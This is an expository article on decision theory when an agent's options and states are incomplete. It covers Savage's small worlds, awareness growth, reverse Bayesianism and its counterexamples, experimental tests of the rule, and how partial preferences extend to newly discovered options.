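# Choosing well while the options are still being discovered

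## What decision theory assumes about the list of options

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose when the result depends partly on facts the agent does not know. Economists, philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists all use it, and most of them start from a table of what the agent could do, what might be true, and what would follow in each case. The theory supplies a rule for choosing once the table exists, but it usually does not address how the table is made. People who choose a career, a source of energy or a chess move draw up the table as they go, and often discover halfway through that part of it was missing. Computer scientists and economists have studied agents in that position since the late 1980s, and philosophers have joined them more recently.

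### The decision table

*Beyond Uncertainty*, by the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson, describes a tenant who is wondering whether to buy an apartment. She has heard that her rent might go up, and is mainly concerned about whether she can make ends meet. The original case has no numbers, so the ones that follow are hypothetical.

| State | Probability | Utility if she rents | Utility if she buys |
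|---|---|---|---|
| Rent goes up | 0.4 | 20 | 60 |
| Rent stays the same or falls | 0.6 | 90 | 60 |

Renting and buying are her *acts*. The rows are *states*, ways the world might be that affect the result but that her choice does not influence. An act and a state together determine an *outcome*, such as owning an apartment while rents rise. A *probability* measures how confident she is in a state, and the probabilities of all the states sum to one. A *utility* measures how much she values an outcome. The zero point and unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, but the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities matter.

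The *expected utility* of an act is the sum, over all states, of the probability of the state times the utility of the outcome. Renting has an expected utility of 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 90 = 62, slightly more than buying, which has a utility of 60 in either state. The standard rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility, so the tenant should keep renting.

The best-known defence of maximising expected utility is a family of theorems about consistency. They apply to an agent who can rank a very rich set of options and whose ranking obeys certain conditions, such as transitivity (if she ranks A over B and B over C, she ranks A over C). The theorems establish that such an agent chooses as if she had probabilities and utilities and maximised expected utility. But consistency concerns only how the judgements she already has fit together, so she can satisfy every condition and still have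 left out what mattered most.

The tenant's calculation needs a table that is complete in three ways. Every act worth considering must have a column, because the rule picks the best act in the table. Taking in a lodger to share the rent has no column, so the rule cannot pick it. Every relevant state must have a row. The tenant has divided all of her confidence between two rows, which leaves none for anything else her landlord might do. She must also be able to put a number on each outcome, and so compare any two, including those she has only just heard of.

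Decision theorists have gradually let more of the decision table depend on the agent. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern took the probabilities and outcomes as given and let agents differ only in what they valued. A decade later, the statistician Leonard Savage let the probabilities depend on the agent too, but still took the states and outcomes as given. Steele and Stefánsson think the list itself should be next to depend on the agent.

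### Savage's small worlds

Savage knew how much his theory required. *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972) defines a state as a description of the world that leaves no relevant aspect undescribed, and an act as a function that attaches a consequence to every state. Under these definitions, a chain of choices becomes a single choice of a whole plan, made at the start. In Savage's example, a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and must decide whether to break a sixth, possibly rotten, straight in with them. If it ruins the omelet, the cook faces a new decision about breakfast. Savage's answer is that "break into bowl" should have been listed as several acts, such as breaking the egg into the bowl and having toast if the egg is rotten, or breaking it in and taking the family to a restaurant if it is.

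Savage summed up this approach in the proverb "Look before you leap" and contrasted it with "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". Taken to its extreme, the first proverb would require a person to consider every possible policy for the rest of their life, in full detail, and choose one now. Savage called this ridiculous because no human could do anything like it. He added that planning a picnic or playing a game of chess this way is also "utterly beyond our power", even when the states and acts are cut down to the narrowest reasonable limits.

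On Savage's account, people instead work within a *small world*, a problem simple enough to survey, rather than the *grand world* that contains everything. A small world ordinarily merges states by ignoring differences between them, without leaving any out. If a cook cares only about the one brown egg in a dozen, the state "the brown egg is rotten" covers 2,048 states of the whole dozen, one for each combination of good and rotten among the other eleven eggs. The tenant's table does leave a state out, because its two rows cover only the landlord raising the rent or keeping it the same, and a landlord who sells the apartment does neither.

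Merging can also cause errors. In another of Savage's examples, a man named Jones is deciding whether to buy a convertible. He may treat owning it as a sure outcome, but its value depends on whether he gets his long vacation somewhere warm. Every outcome in a small world is a gamble in the grand one. Savage proved that a small world can meet all his consistency conditions and yield the right utilities, but still yield the wrong probabilities. Suppose Jones thinks the vacation is as likely as not, and that the convertible is worth 30 to him if he goes and 10 if he stays home. An observer who infers his probabilities from his bets, with the car as the prize and its value treated as constant, will calculate the probability of the vacation as (0.5 × 30) / (0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 10), or 0.75. Savage thought such mistakes unlikely in practice, but admitted that he had no usable test for them. He also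 admitted that he could give no general criteria for choosing small worlds, and left the choice to judgement and experience.

Later theorists have read this as a limit on the theory itself. On their reading, Bayesian decision theory, which combines expected utility with the agent's own probabilities and a rule for updating them on evidence, is valid only where the agent can work out every choice in advance. *Making decisions in large worlds* defends this view and attributes it to Savage. A large world is one where some choices cannot be worked out until they arise.

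### Four kinds of ignorance

Not knowing what will happen can mean several different problems, which call for different remedies. In the 1920s, Australians considered releasing a moth to eat the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. Steele and Stefánsson imagine a conservationist who has to make this decision without knowing whether the moth will eat the cactus. This is ordinary uncertainty about *which state is true*. Her decision table has a row for each answer, and evidence can shift the probabilities between them.

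Suppose it has not crossed her mind that the moth might eat native plants and become a pest itself. Now she has *not thought of a state*. No evidence about the moth's taste for cactus will repair this, since she has no row for it to bear on. (The real moth did wipe out the prickly pear, which is a reminder that an incomplete table can still lead to a good choice.)

An agent may also *not have thought of an act*. Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, when some people considered imported coal a workable alternative. Decision-makers at the time presumably had not thought of generating large amounts of power from wind or sunlight. They could have forecast the results of using coal and water perfectly and still not known that their list of options was incomplete.

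Finally, an agent can have *thought of an act without having worked out its consequences*. A chess player may see that she can legally sacrifice her queen without seeing that the sacrifice wins, even though this follows from rules she knows. Savage's own example is the decimal expansion of π, about which a person could in principle learn anything by thinking hard enough. He handles everyday ignorance of consequences by adding states to the table. If a cook is unsure whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelet, the table can include states in which it does and states in which it does not. Doing the same for the queen sacrifice would add a state in which it wins and one in which it does not, but one of these is logically impossible, and the player cannot tell which.

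Other classifications make similar distinctions. *Decision making under great uncertainty*, for instance, separates "uncertainty of demarcation", where the options themselves are not well determined, from cases where the consequences of some option are unknown.

### Awareness and how it grows

An agent's *awareness* is the set of possibilities she could take into account now, without further evidence or reflection. Steele and Stefánsson deliberately define it so that unawareness covers both the early industrialist who had no concept of a global greenhouse effect and the tenant who knows that landlords sell apartments but does not happen to think of it this evening.

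Elliott (2018), in *Unawareness and Implicit Belief*, defines unawareness more narrowly, as lacking the basic concepts needed to entertain a proposition. On this definition, the tenant is aware of the sale all along, and only the industrialist is unaware. Elliott traces much of the confusion to the founding work of the computer scientists Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern in the 1980s, which used "awareness" for being able to entertain a possibility, attending to it, having considered it in one's reasoning, and being able to derive it in a given time. The economist Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, describes unawareness as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information, which sounds like the narrow sense, though he also glosses "aware" as "paying attention to". The wide sense is more useful for a theory of choice, because the same row is missing and the tenant's calculation goes wrong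 by the same amount whether she has forgotten about sales or never had the concept.

*Awareness growth* occurs when an agent comes to consider possibilities she did not consider before. The tenant's table can grow in two ways. First, she realises that her landlord might sell, which would leave her without a home. This is an *expansion*, which adds a possibility outside all those considered so far. The new row has a utility of 0 for renting and 60 for buying. If she gives it a probability of 0.1 and scales the old rows down in proportion, their probabilities become 0.36 and 0.54. This scaling follows a contested rule, reverse Bayesianism, under which awareness growth leaves the relative probabilities of the old possibilities unchanged. Renting now scores 55.8 and buying still scores 60, so she should buy. With these utilities, any probability of a sale above about 3 per cent reverses her choice.

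Then she hears that the central bank may raise interest rates, which would make her mortgage more expensive. This is a *refinement*, because it splits possibilities she had already considered into finer ones. She puts the chance of a rise at 0.3, whatever her landlord does, and revalues buying at 30 if rates rise and 65 if they do not.

| State | Probability | Utility if she rents | Utility if she buys |
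|---|---|---|---|
| Rent goes up, interest goes up | 0.108 | 20 | 30 |
| Rent goes up, interest does not | 0.252 | 20 | 65 |
| Rent same or lower, interest goes up | 0.162 | 90 | 30 |
| Rent same or lower, interest does not | 0.378 | 90 | 65 |
| Landlord sells, interest goes up | 0.030 | 0 | 30 |
| Landlord sells, interest does not | 0.070 | 0 | 65 |

Renting still scores 55.8, but buying drops to 54.5, so the advice reverses again. The tenant's earlier figure of 60 did not have to equal the new average. Savage's small-world cook knows what is in the states being merged, whereas the tenant had never weighed the two interest rates against each other. She was consistent and applied the rule correctly at each stage.

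Steele and Stefánsson distinguish the two kinds of growth by the length of the descriptions. A pure expansion adds new possibilities and leaves the descriptions of the old ones unchanged. A pure refinement replaces every old description with longer ones, so "rent goes up" becomes "rent goes up and interest goes up" and "rent goes up and interest does not go up". Real cases can mix the two.

In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson (2024) argues that expansion is a form of refinement rather than a separate kind of awareness growth. De Canson imagines someone holding a wrapped book who considers that it might be a novel or a collection of poems. Coming to ask whether it is a paperback or a hardback plainly refines those possibilities, while coming to think of short stories seems to add one. De Canson counts both as refinement, on the grounds that all awareness growth consists in drawing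 distinctions one could not draw before within a space of possibilities that never changes. This view requires a catch-all, a placeholder for everything the agent has not yet thought of. Steele and Stefánsson object that a person with no inkling of having missed something has no such placeholder in mind.

A tempting way to avoid the issue is to draw one big table and record on it which possibilities the agent is unaware of. Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini showed in 1998 that the standard model does not allow this, and Schipper gives a short version of the proof. Four conditions look harmless:

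- An agent unaware of something does not know it, and does not know that she does not know it.
- She never knows of any particular thing that she is unaware of it.
- If she is unaware of a thing, she is also unaware of being unaware of it.
- She knows whatever is true in every state.

Suppose the tenant is unaware of the sale. By the third condition, she is also unaware of her own unawareness. The first condition then implies that she does not know that she does not know she is unaware. But by the second condition, there is no state in which she knows she is unaware. "She does not know she is unaware" is therefore true in every state, so by the fourth condition she must know it. This is a contradiction, so nobody in such a model is ever unaware of anything. Elliott argues that the force of the result depends on how one interprets the model. Many economists have responded by giving up the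 single table and letting agents with different awareness have different sets of states. Steele and Stefánsson do the same.

### Trees, strategies and equilibrium

When the outcome depends on what other agents choose, a game replaces the table. A *game tree* is a diagram of all possible sequences of moves. It starts from a single point, each branch is a move, and every path ends in a payoff for each player. If some information is hidden, such as another player's cards, a player may be unable to tell which of several points in the tree she has reached, and must then act the same way at all of them.

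A *strategy* applies Savage's idea of a complete plan to games. It gives an instruction for every point at which the player might have to move. The number of strategies grows much faster than the number of positions. If two players alternate for four moves in total, with three choices each time, the game tree has only 81 endings. But the second player may have to move at any of 30 points, 3 on her first turn and 27 on her second, so she has 3 to the power of 30 strategies, about 206 trillion.

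A game is *zero-sum* if whatever one player wins the other loses, as in chess. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a player at least the equilibrium payoff on average, whatever the opponent does.

The definition covers every possible strategy, so an equilibrium depends on a complete list, as the tenant's decision did. Suppose two people play rock-paper-scissors but have thought only of rock and paper. Paper beats rock, so both play paper, every round is a draw, and neither can do better with the moves they know. This is an equilibrium of the game as they see it, but it lasts only until one of them thinks of scissors. With all three moves on the list, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose at random, playing each move with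 probability one third.

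## Revising probabilities when new possibilities come to mind

When the tenant realised that her landlord might sell, she gave the sale a probability of 0.1 and scaled her other probabilities down in proportion. She could not have reached those numbers by *conditioning*, the usual rule for revising probabilities. After learning A, an agent who conditions sets her new probability for any B to P(A and B) / P(A), where P stands for her old probabilities. The tenant could have used this formula if she had learned that her rent was going up, because she already had a probability for that, but she had none for the sale.

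Treating the missing probability as zero does not help, because the formula would then divide by zero. Zero would also misdescribe the tenant, who had no view about the sale at all. An agent who gives an event zero probability is certain that it will not happen and, as Schipper (2025) notes in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, would gladly bet everything she owns against it. Conditioning also only removes the possibilities that the agent's evidence excludes and rescales the probabilities of the rest, but the tenant needs to add a possibility.

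Steele and Stefánsson split conditioning into two parts. The agent becomes certain of what she has learned, and her probabilities conditional on it stay the same. This is conservative, because she changes only what the evidence bears on. Reverse Bayesianism, the rule behind the tenant's scaling, extends the same idea to agents whose list of possibilities gets longer.

### States built from acts and outcomes

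The rule comes from the economists Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*. Unlike Savage, they construct the list of states from the acts and outcomes the agent knows about, so a state specifies what each act would lead to. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, give the example of an injured athlete deciding whether to take a painkiller. He thinks he will be ready to compete either next month or next year.

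| State | If he takes the drug | If he abstains | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Next month | Next month | 0 |
| 2 | Next month | Next year | 0.5 |
| 3 | Next year | Next month | 0 |
| 4 | Next year | Next year | 0.5 |

He considers a return next month impossible without the drug, which rules out states 1 and 3, and an even chance with it.

With *m* acts and *n* outcomes there are *n* to the power of *m* states, here 2² = 4. If the athlete thinks of a third outcome, such as never competing again, there are 3² = 9. The four old states remain and five are added, so this is an expansion. If he thinks of a third act instead, such as surgery, there are 2³ = 8. Each old state splits in two according to what surgery would lead to, so this is a refinement. He might also find out that a known act can have a known outcome he had thought impossible. The number of states then stays the same, but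 some that had zero probability become possible.

Karni and Vierø use consistency axioms to link an agent's preferences before and after a discovery. If two bets pay the same as each other in every new state and differ only in the old ones, the agent must still prefer whichever bet she preferred before the discovery. Karni and Vierø also assume that her attitude to known risks stays the same.

This is enough to keep the ratios between her old probabilities the same. Suppose she gives two states probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. She is then indifferent between a bet worth 2 units of utility in the first state and a bet worth 3 in the second, since each has an expected utility of 1.2. Now she thinks of a third state, in which both bets pay nothing. By consistency she is still indifferent. Twice her new probability for the first state must therefore equal three times her new probability for the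 second, which keeps their ratio at 3 to 2.

In general, if P is her old probability and P′ her new one, then for any two old states *s* and *t* that she considered possible,

P′(*s*) / P′(*t*) = P(*s*) / P(*t*).

If the new states have a total probability of δ, the probability of each old state becomes P′(*s*) = (1 − δ) × P(*s*). With δ = 0.2, the probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.48 and 0.32. When a new act splits the old states into finer ones, the formula for ratios applies to the total probability of the finer states that make up each old state.

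If the agent later rules the new state out, conditioning gives her 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6 and 0.32 / 0.8 = 0.4, her original probabilities. This is why the rule is called "reverse Bayesianism". The rule does not depend on her maximising expected utility. In *Probabilistic Sophistication and Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2013) derived it from weaker axioms, which require only that she have probabilities and choose in line with them.

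### How much probability the newcomer gets

The axioms do not determine δ, as Karni and Vierø acknowledged. The agent above could have given the new state a probability of 0.01 or 0.9 and still satisfied the axioms. This is a serious gap for someone with a decision to make. The tenant's choice between renting and buying depended on whether a sale was more than about 3 per cent likely, and reverse Bayesianism does not help her estimate that probability.

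When there are several new states, the agent also has to divide δ among them. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) narrows this second gap by assuming *act independence*, which means that what one act would lead to is statistically independent of what any other would lead to. Suppose a doctor is considering two unrelated treatments and hears of a side effect she had never thought of. She puts its probability at 0.1 for the first treatment and 0.2 for the second. Under act independence, the probability that neither would cause it is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so every old state keeps 72 per cent of its probability. The remaining 0.28 divides into 0.08 for the first treatment alone causing it, 0.18 for the second alone and 0.02 for both. The doctor divides the 0.08 and the 0.18 further, each in proportion to her old probabilities for the results of the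 treatment that would not cause the side effect.

She still had to supply the 0.1 and the 0.2. Chakravarty and colleagues assume that an agent learns such figures during the discovery, which may be true of a doctor reading a trial report but not of a tenant who has just had a worrying thought. The independence assumption also fails in many ordinary cases. For example, the risks of catching HIV from shared needles and from unprotected sex both depend on how common the virus is. The assumption is more plausible for the risks that fracking would contaminate groundwater and that imported liquefied gas would catch fire, which are probably unrelated.

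Without act independence, the agent also needs to know correlations. Suppose she discovers a new act with a 0.2 chance of success, and one of her old states had a probability of 0.5. Under act independence, the finer state in which the old description holds and the new act succeeds has a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. If the correlation between the two is 0.25, Chakravarty and colleagues add 0.25 × √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.05, for a total of 0.15. An agent who has only just thought of the act will rarely know the correlation that precisely.

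### When a discovery rules out old states

When an agent's awareness grows, she may learn that a state she considered possible is impossible, though the original theory assumed that such states stay possible. In Karni and colleagues' story, the athlete finds out that the painkiller is highly addictive. If he takes it, he will need rehabilitation and cannot compete next month, and he may never compete again. The discovery adds a new outcome, but it also eliminates state 2, in which the drug gets him back next month. He had given that state a probability of 0.5.

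Karni and colleagues allow for this by weakening the consistency axiom, so that it covers only bets that differ in states the agent considers possible both before and after the discovery. The ratios between the probabilities of those states then stay constant. The athlete has only one such state, state 4, so the rule does not constrain how he divides all his probability between it and a new state in which the drug ends his career and abstaining brings him back next year.

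Under the revised theory, a discovery either eliminates an old state or leaves its probability relative to other old states unchanged. Karni and colleagues defend this by arguing that evidence can falsify a hypothesis but can only support one, never prove it, so an agent may reasonably keep her relative beliefs unless a hypothesis is falsified. Critics of reverse Bayesianism focus on cases where a new idea makes one old possibility look more likely than another without refuting either.

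### Counterexamples

Steele and Stefánsson ask you to imagine seeing your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she was supposedly working late. You conclude that they are having an affair. Then someone suggests they might be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which had not occurred to you. This makes you doubt the affair much more than it makes you doubt that they are just warm friends.

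Suppose you began with a probability of 0.9 for an affair and 0.1 for friendship, and you now give the party a probability of 0.5. If there is no party, you still think an affair 90 per cent likely, but if there is one, only 10 per cent. Your new probability for an affair is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so the ratio of affair to friendship has fallen from 9:1 to 1:1. This change seems reasonable. Steele and Stefánsson think physicists' probabilities shifted in the same way when Einstein's special theory of relativity gave them a new reason to expect the measured speed of light to be the same however fast the observer moves.

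The example is consistent with Karni and Vierø's theorem, which is about complete states. The ratio of "affair and no party" to "friendship and no party" is still 9 to 1. The ratio that changed is between two broader claims, each true in some old states and some new ones. But people mostly reason and act on broader claims, and several philosophers had endorsed the rule for such claims.

A defender could adopt a weaker principle instead, which Steele and Stefánsson call *awareness rigidity*. Under this principle, the agent's probabilities stay the same conditional on the possibilities she was already aware of. In the party case, those are the possibilities in which there is no party, and her probabilities conditional on them did stay the same.

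Refinement causes trouble even for this weaker principle. Suppose you are going to a cinema that shows only films in French or German, and you think a thriller and a comedy equally likely. Then you realise that your French and German are poor, so the difficulty of the dialogue matters. You know that the owner is simple-minded and has probably picked something easy to follow, and you associate simple dialogue with thrillers. If you put simple dialogue at 0.8, and a thriller at 0.7 given simple dialogue and 0.4 given difficult dialogue, your probability for a thriller rises from 0.5 to 0.64. But the discovery split every old possibility and added none outside them, so "how things were before" still covers everything, and awareness rigidity would keep the probability of a thriller at 0.5.

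The philosopher Anna Mahtani has a simpler case, which Steele and Stefánsson quote. You are about to see a fair ten-pence coin tossed, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. You therefore give 0.5 to heads, 0.5 to tails and 0.5 to seeing a lion. Then you realise that some of these coins have Stonehenge on the tails side. Heads and tails should stay at 0.5, and the lion should drop a little, perhaps to 0.4. But Reverse Bayesianism would keep the ratio of heads to the lion at 1 to 1, because they are incompatible possibilities that you already had in mind. If heads stays at 0.5, the lion must too, which leaves no probability for Stonehenge.

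Another of Mahtani's cases concerns whether the person around is the landlord or the tenant. Bradley (2022), in *Attitudes, deliberation and decisions*, puts the difficulty in general form. Suppose you give the landlord and the tenant a probability of 0.5 each and then realise that it might be a stranger. If this is an expansion, the landlord and the tenant must remain equally likely. But it is also a refinement of "the landlord" and "not the landlord", which were equally likely too, so the landlord must be exactly as likely as the tenant and the stranger put together. Both can hold only if the stranger has a probability of zero. The clash arises because the same growth in awareness fits two descriptions, not because of any evidence.

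### Replies to the counterexamples

Bradley defended a version of reverse Bayesianism in an earlier book and still does. His main principle is that an agent should revise part of her beliefs only if what she learns gives her a reason to. Suppose you have studied two racehorses, Speedy and Steady, believing that no others can enter, and at the last minute you hear of a third you know nothing about. Bradley thinks you have no reason to change your view of how Speedy compares with Steady. He accepts that a new idea can prompt further inquiry or inference, as the suggestion of a party does, but he would model this as a separate, later step.

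Steele and Stefánsson reply that the later step would be oddly spontaneous learning, since you receive no new evidence between thinking of the party and doubting the affair. Bradley's division works well for the third horse, because becoming aware of it gives you no other information. It is less convincing for the party, because you can hardly understand the suggestion without seeing that it would explain what you saw.

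The number of steps in a revision can also affect what an agent does. If the athlete recognizes the danger of addiction first, and only later sees that the drug rules out competing next month, he may take the drug in the meantime. Karni and colleagues suggest studying how people actually revise by recording the odds they would accept immediately after a discovery and again after a delay.

Bradley calls Mahtani's objection "completely sound", but rejects her remedy. She suggests that people already have unconscious attitudes, in the form of dispositions to bet or assent, towards possibilities they have never thought of. On this view, awareness growth poses no special problem, because people can condition as usual on whatever information comes with the new thought. In reply, Bradley imagines that he has never heard of a quetzal, but is disposed to bet at even odds on any claim about an unfamiliar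 thing whose name begins with "q". That disposition would give him no reason to think it 50 per cent likely that quetzals can fly.

Bradley prefers a proposal by the philosopher Joe Roussos, in which the agent decides which new possibility is the counterpart of each old one before applying the rule. If the counterpart of "tails" is "lion or Stonehenge", heads and tails stay equally probable and the probability of the lion can fall. If the counterpart of "the tenant" is still just "the tenant", the landlord and the tenant stay equally probable, and both become less probable to allow for the stranger. Contradiction arises only when the agent uses both mappings at once. Bradley admits that the theory still needs an account of why one mapping is better than another. Until it has one, the agent has to rely largely on their own sense of what has stayed the same.

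Including a catch-all is another way to remove the clash. Schipper describes someone drawing balls from an urn who gives probability 1/2 to red, 1/4 to blue and 1/4 to "a new colour". When she draws a green ball, she can leave red and blue unchanged and split the remaining 1/4 into 1/16 for green and 3/16 for colours still unseen. "Not red" never meant the same as "blue" for her, so the two descriptions of her discovery agree. De Canson, whom Schipper lists among the rule's defenders, also relies on a catch-all, so Steele and Stefánsson's objection to catch-alls applies here too.

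### When the ratios do stay constant

Steele and Stefánsson conclude that no general rule of this conservative kind exists for awareness growth. They do state conditions under which the old ratio between two claims, A and B, survives. Let T stand for the possibilities already in view and N for the new ones. The new probability of A is

P′(A) = P′(T) × P′(A given T) + P′(N) × P′(A given N),

and likewise for B. Suppose awareness rigidity holds for these two claims, so that P′(A given T) equals the old P(A), and the same is true of B. Suppose also that the new possibilities favour neither claim, either because both are impossible under N or because they stand in their old ratio there. Then both terms of the sum have the old ratio, and so does the total.

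They call this *restricted reverse Bayesianism*. It follows from its own conditions by simple algebra, so it adds no instruction beyond them, but the agent can use it to see what to check. In one version of their story, the tenant thinks noisy neighbours are twice as likely as quiet ones in the apartment she might buy. The chance that her landlord will sell has no bearing on this, so the ratio should stay at 2 to 1. The ratio between the probabilities of her rent rising and not rising should also stay the same, provided that thinking about a sale does not change her view of what the landlord would do if he kept the apartment. If it reminds her that local property prices are climbing, she has no reason to keep that ratio fixed.

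Schipper questions the rule for a different reason. An agent who discovers that her list of possibilities was defective may doubt the probabilities she based on it. Schipper therefore gives her a *second-order belief*, a distribution of confidence over several candidate sets of probabilities, and has her act on the candidate she trusts most.

Suppose she has 90 per cent confidence in a candidate that gives a claim p a probability of 1/2, and 10 per cent in one that gives p a probability of 2/3. She then becomes aware of a second claim, q, which splits each of her two states in two. Reverse Bayesianism does not determine how to divide a state's probability between its two parts, so a candidate can have many permissible successors. Suppose the first candidate has ten successors, each with 9 per cent confidence, and the second has just one, with the full 10 per cent. She now trusts the second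 candidate's successor most, so she switches to it, and her probability for p rises from 1/2 to 2/3. An observer would say that she had violated reverse Bayesianism, although she followed it in revising every candidate and her confidence in each. The example works however small her initial doubt about the first candidate, as long as that candidate has enough successors.

This result depends largely on her acting on one candidate alone. If she averaged over all of them, weighted by her confidence in each, her probability for p would be about 0.52 both before and after. Schipper's procedure borrows from a model by the economist Pietro Ortoleva, in which an agent abandons her favourite candidate after an event it made very unlikely. Ortoleva keeps the set of candidates fixed, whereas in Schipper's procedure the set changes with the agent's awareness, and a new idea is enough to make her abandon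 her favourite without any new data. Schipper thinks this procedure suits experiences and ideas that transform a person's outlook, and that ordinary reverse Bayesianism suits more modest discoveries.

### Laboratory tests

In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2020) tested whether people revise their probabilities in this way. They showed 344 participants in Heidelberg and Karlsruhe twenty draws from an urn containing 24 balls worth 80 tokens and 36 worth 190, without revealing these numbers. Participants estimated the probability of each prize under a payment scheme that rewarded honest answers. The experimenters then brought out a second urn, which they had kept hidden, revealed a new prize of either 15 or 375 tokens, and tipped the urn's 15 balls into the first. Participants then gave new estimates. The true probabilities of the original prizes fell from 0.4 and 0.6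 to 0.32 and 0.48, and the new prize had a probability of 0.2.

It would have been deceptive to promise participants that nothing would change and then make a change that affected their pay, so the experimenters ran two versions. Some participants were told that the urn held "two and only two prizes" and got no warning of the second urn, but their pay for the first valuation depended on the urn's original contents. Others were told in advance that new balls might appear, and their pay depended on the altered urn from the start.

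People lowered their estimates for the old prizes by an average of 8 to 14 percentage points. Only about a fifth kept the ratio between these estimates exactly constant, but most of the others changed it only slightly, and their changes roughly cancelled out. Becker and colleagues found no systematic shift in three of the four groups. In the fourth, where participants had a warning and the new prize was the large one, 61 out of 100 moved the ratio one way and 29 the other, though generally not far. In every group, a Bayesian test favoured no change over a change, by a factor of 6.6 to 16.4.

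A later presentation, also called *Reverse Bayesianism* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2023), describes a second experiment, which used virtual urns of 100 marbles and 174 students at Warwick Business School. The students drew 30 marbles from each urn without knowing which colours it contained. After every draw, they gave a probability for each colour seen so far and for any other colour. When a third or fourth colour appeared, the ratios between the earlier ones again showed no significant shift once the researchers had corrected for the number of tests. The evidence is weaker here, partly because many students left their estimates unchanged. They may have done so because a button on the screen let them refill their previous answers. When a new colour appeared, the students also made the familiar mistake of giving that colour and the remaining "any other colour" category more probability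 in total than they had given the whole category before.

In the first experiment, participants could leave room for prizes they had not seen by giving estimates that added up to less than one. Before the second urn appeared, almost nobody did. According to Becker and colleagues, the estimates of 327 out of 344 people added up to exactly one, including those of 182 of the 193 who had heard that new prizes might appear.

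Both experiments were easy tests of reverse Bayesianism. Adding red marbles to an urn does not change the number of black and white ones already there, so anyone who uses the available information will keep the ratio of black to white constant. Steele and Stefánsson would expect the rule to hold in such cases. *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the research, adds a situation in which the surprise could mean that the old regime no longer held. In that situation, participants eventually abandoned their old beliefs and adopted completely different ones.

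## Extending partial preferences to newly discovered options

A discovery gives an agent new things to value as well as new probabilities to set. When the tenant thought of a sale, she also had to decide how bad it would be to lose her home. In 1966 the economist Kelvin Lancaster complained that consumer theory did not help with such judgements. In a passage that Karni and Vierø quote, he wrote that when a new good appears, the theory replaces the consumer's old utility function with a completely new one. Even a complete account of how she ranks the existing goods then provides no information about her new ranking. Lancaster called a theory that could not use this information "a remarkably empty one". To answer him, a theory would have to explain which old comparisons survive a discovery and what they imply about the new option.

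### Partial preferences and their extensions

A *partial preference* is a ranking that leaves some pairs of options uncompared. Suppose the tenant has decided to buy and is considering an apartment in the centre, one by the park, and a third that is just like the park apartment but has a balcony. She prefers the balcony apartment to the park apartment, but cannot say how either compares with the one in the centre. She is not indifferent between the centre and park apartments, because she would then have to prefer the balcony apartment to the centre one. *Ensemble prospectism* (2017) describes such preferences as "mildly sweetened" and treats them as common.

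An *extension* of a ranking keeps the comparisons already made and adds new ones. If it compares every pair of options, it is a *completion*. Edward Szpilrajn proved that a completion always exists. *Extending Utility Representations of Partial Orders* gives a version of this result for strict partial orders, which are transitive rankings that never place an option above itself. Every strict partial order extends to a strict linear order, which also ranks every pair of different options.

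The proof works by adding one comparison at a time. The tenant takes any uncompared pair, such as the centre and park apartments, and ranks the centre one first. Transitivity may force further comparisons, because anything better than the centre apartment must now also be better than the park one. These could produce a contradiction only if she had already ranked the park apartment above the centre one, which she had not. She can therefore add them and move on to the next uncompared pair. For an infinite list of options, the proof also needs Zorn's lemma, a principle of set theory.

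The tenant could equally well have put the park apartment first. The theorem guarantees at least one completion, and here there are three. Each column of the table gives a utility function for one of them.

| Apartment | Completion 1 | Completion 2 | Completion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Balcony | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Park | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A single utility function cannot represent her partial preference, because it assigns every option a number and any two numbers can be compared. The whole set of functions can represent it if we take her to prefer one option to another when every function gives the first a higher number, as they all do for the balcony apartment over the park one. Where the functions disagree, she has no preference. Bradley's introduction *Decision Theory* constructs the set this way, with one function for each completion. *Partial representations of orderings*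 (2024) credits the economists Özgür Evren and Efe Ok with showing that such a set exists for every transitive preference, complete or not. Sometimes the functions belong to different people, as *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) mentions. For example, a couple buying a home together might count one apartment as better only if both prefer it.

A utility function can represent any complete ranking of a finite list of options, but not every complete ranking of an infinite one. Suppose apartments can have any size and any level of quiet, and the tenant's only firm view is that more of both is better. She could complete her ranking by comparing size first and using quiet only to break ties, but no utility function can represent the result.

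Szpilrajn's theorem does little to answer Lancaster. If a consumer has ranked ten goods from best to worst, an eleventh can go in any of eleven places. An extension keeps the old comparisons by definition, but they don't indicate where the new good belongs.

### Placing a new outcome

Preferences over lotteries, meaning gambles with known chances, contain more information than a ranking of outcomes because they also show the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes. Karni and Vierø assume, in their axiom of *invariant risk preferences*, that a discovery doesn't change how an agent ranks two lotteries if she already knew all their prizes. Her new way of valuing lotteries therefore extends her old one.

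Suppose she knows two outcomes, *a* and *b*, with utilities of 1 and 0, and then discovers a third, *c*. The axiom does not restrict the utility of *c* at all. But now she considers an even chance of *c* or *b*, and judges it exactly as good as having *a* for sure. If she maximises expected utility, then

1 = 0.5 × u(*c*) + 0.5 × 0,

so *c* has a utility of 2. This one judgement determines how she should rank every lottery that includes *c*. A 30 per cent chance of *c*, and otherwise *b*, has an expected utility of 0.6, so it is worse than *a* but better than an even chance of *a* or *b*.

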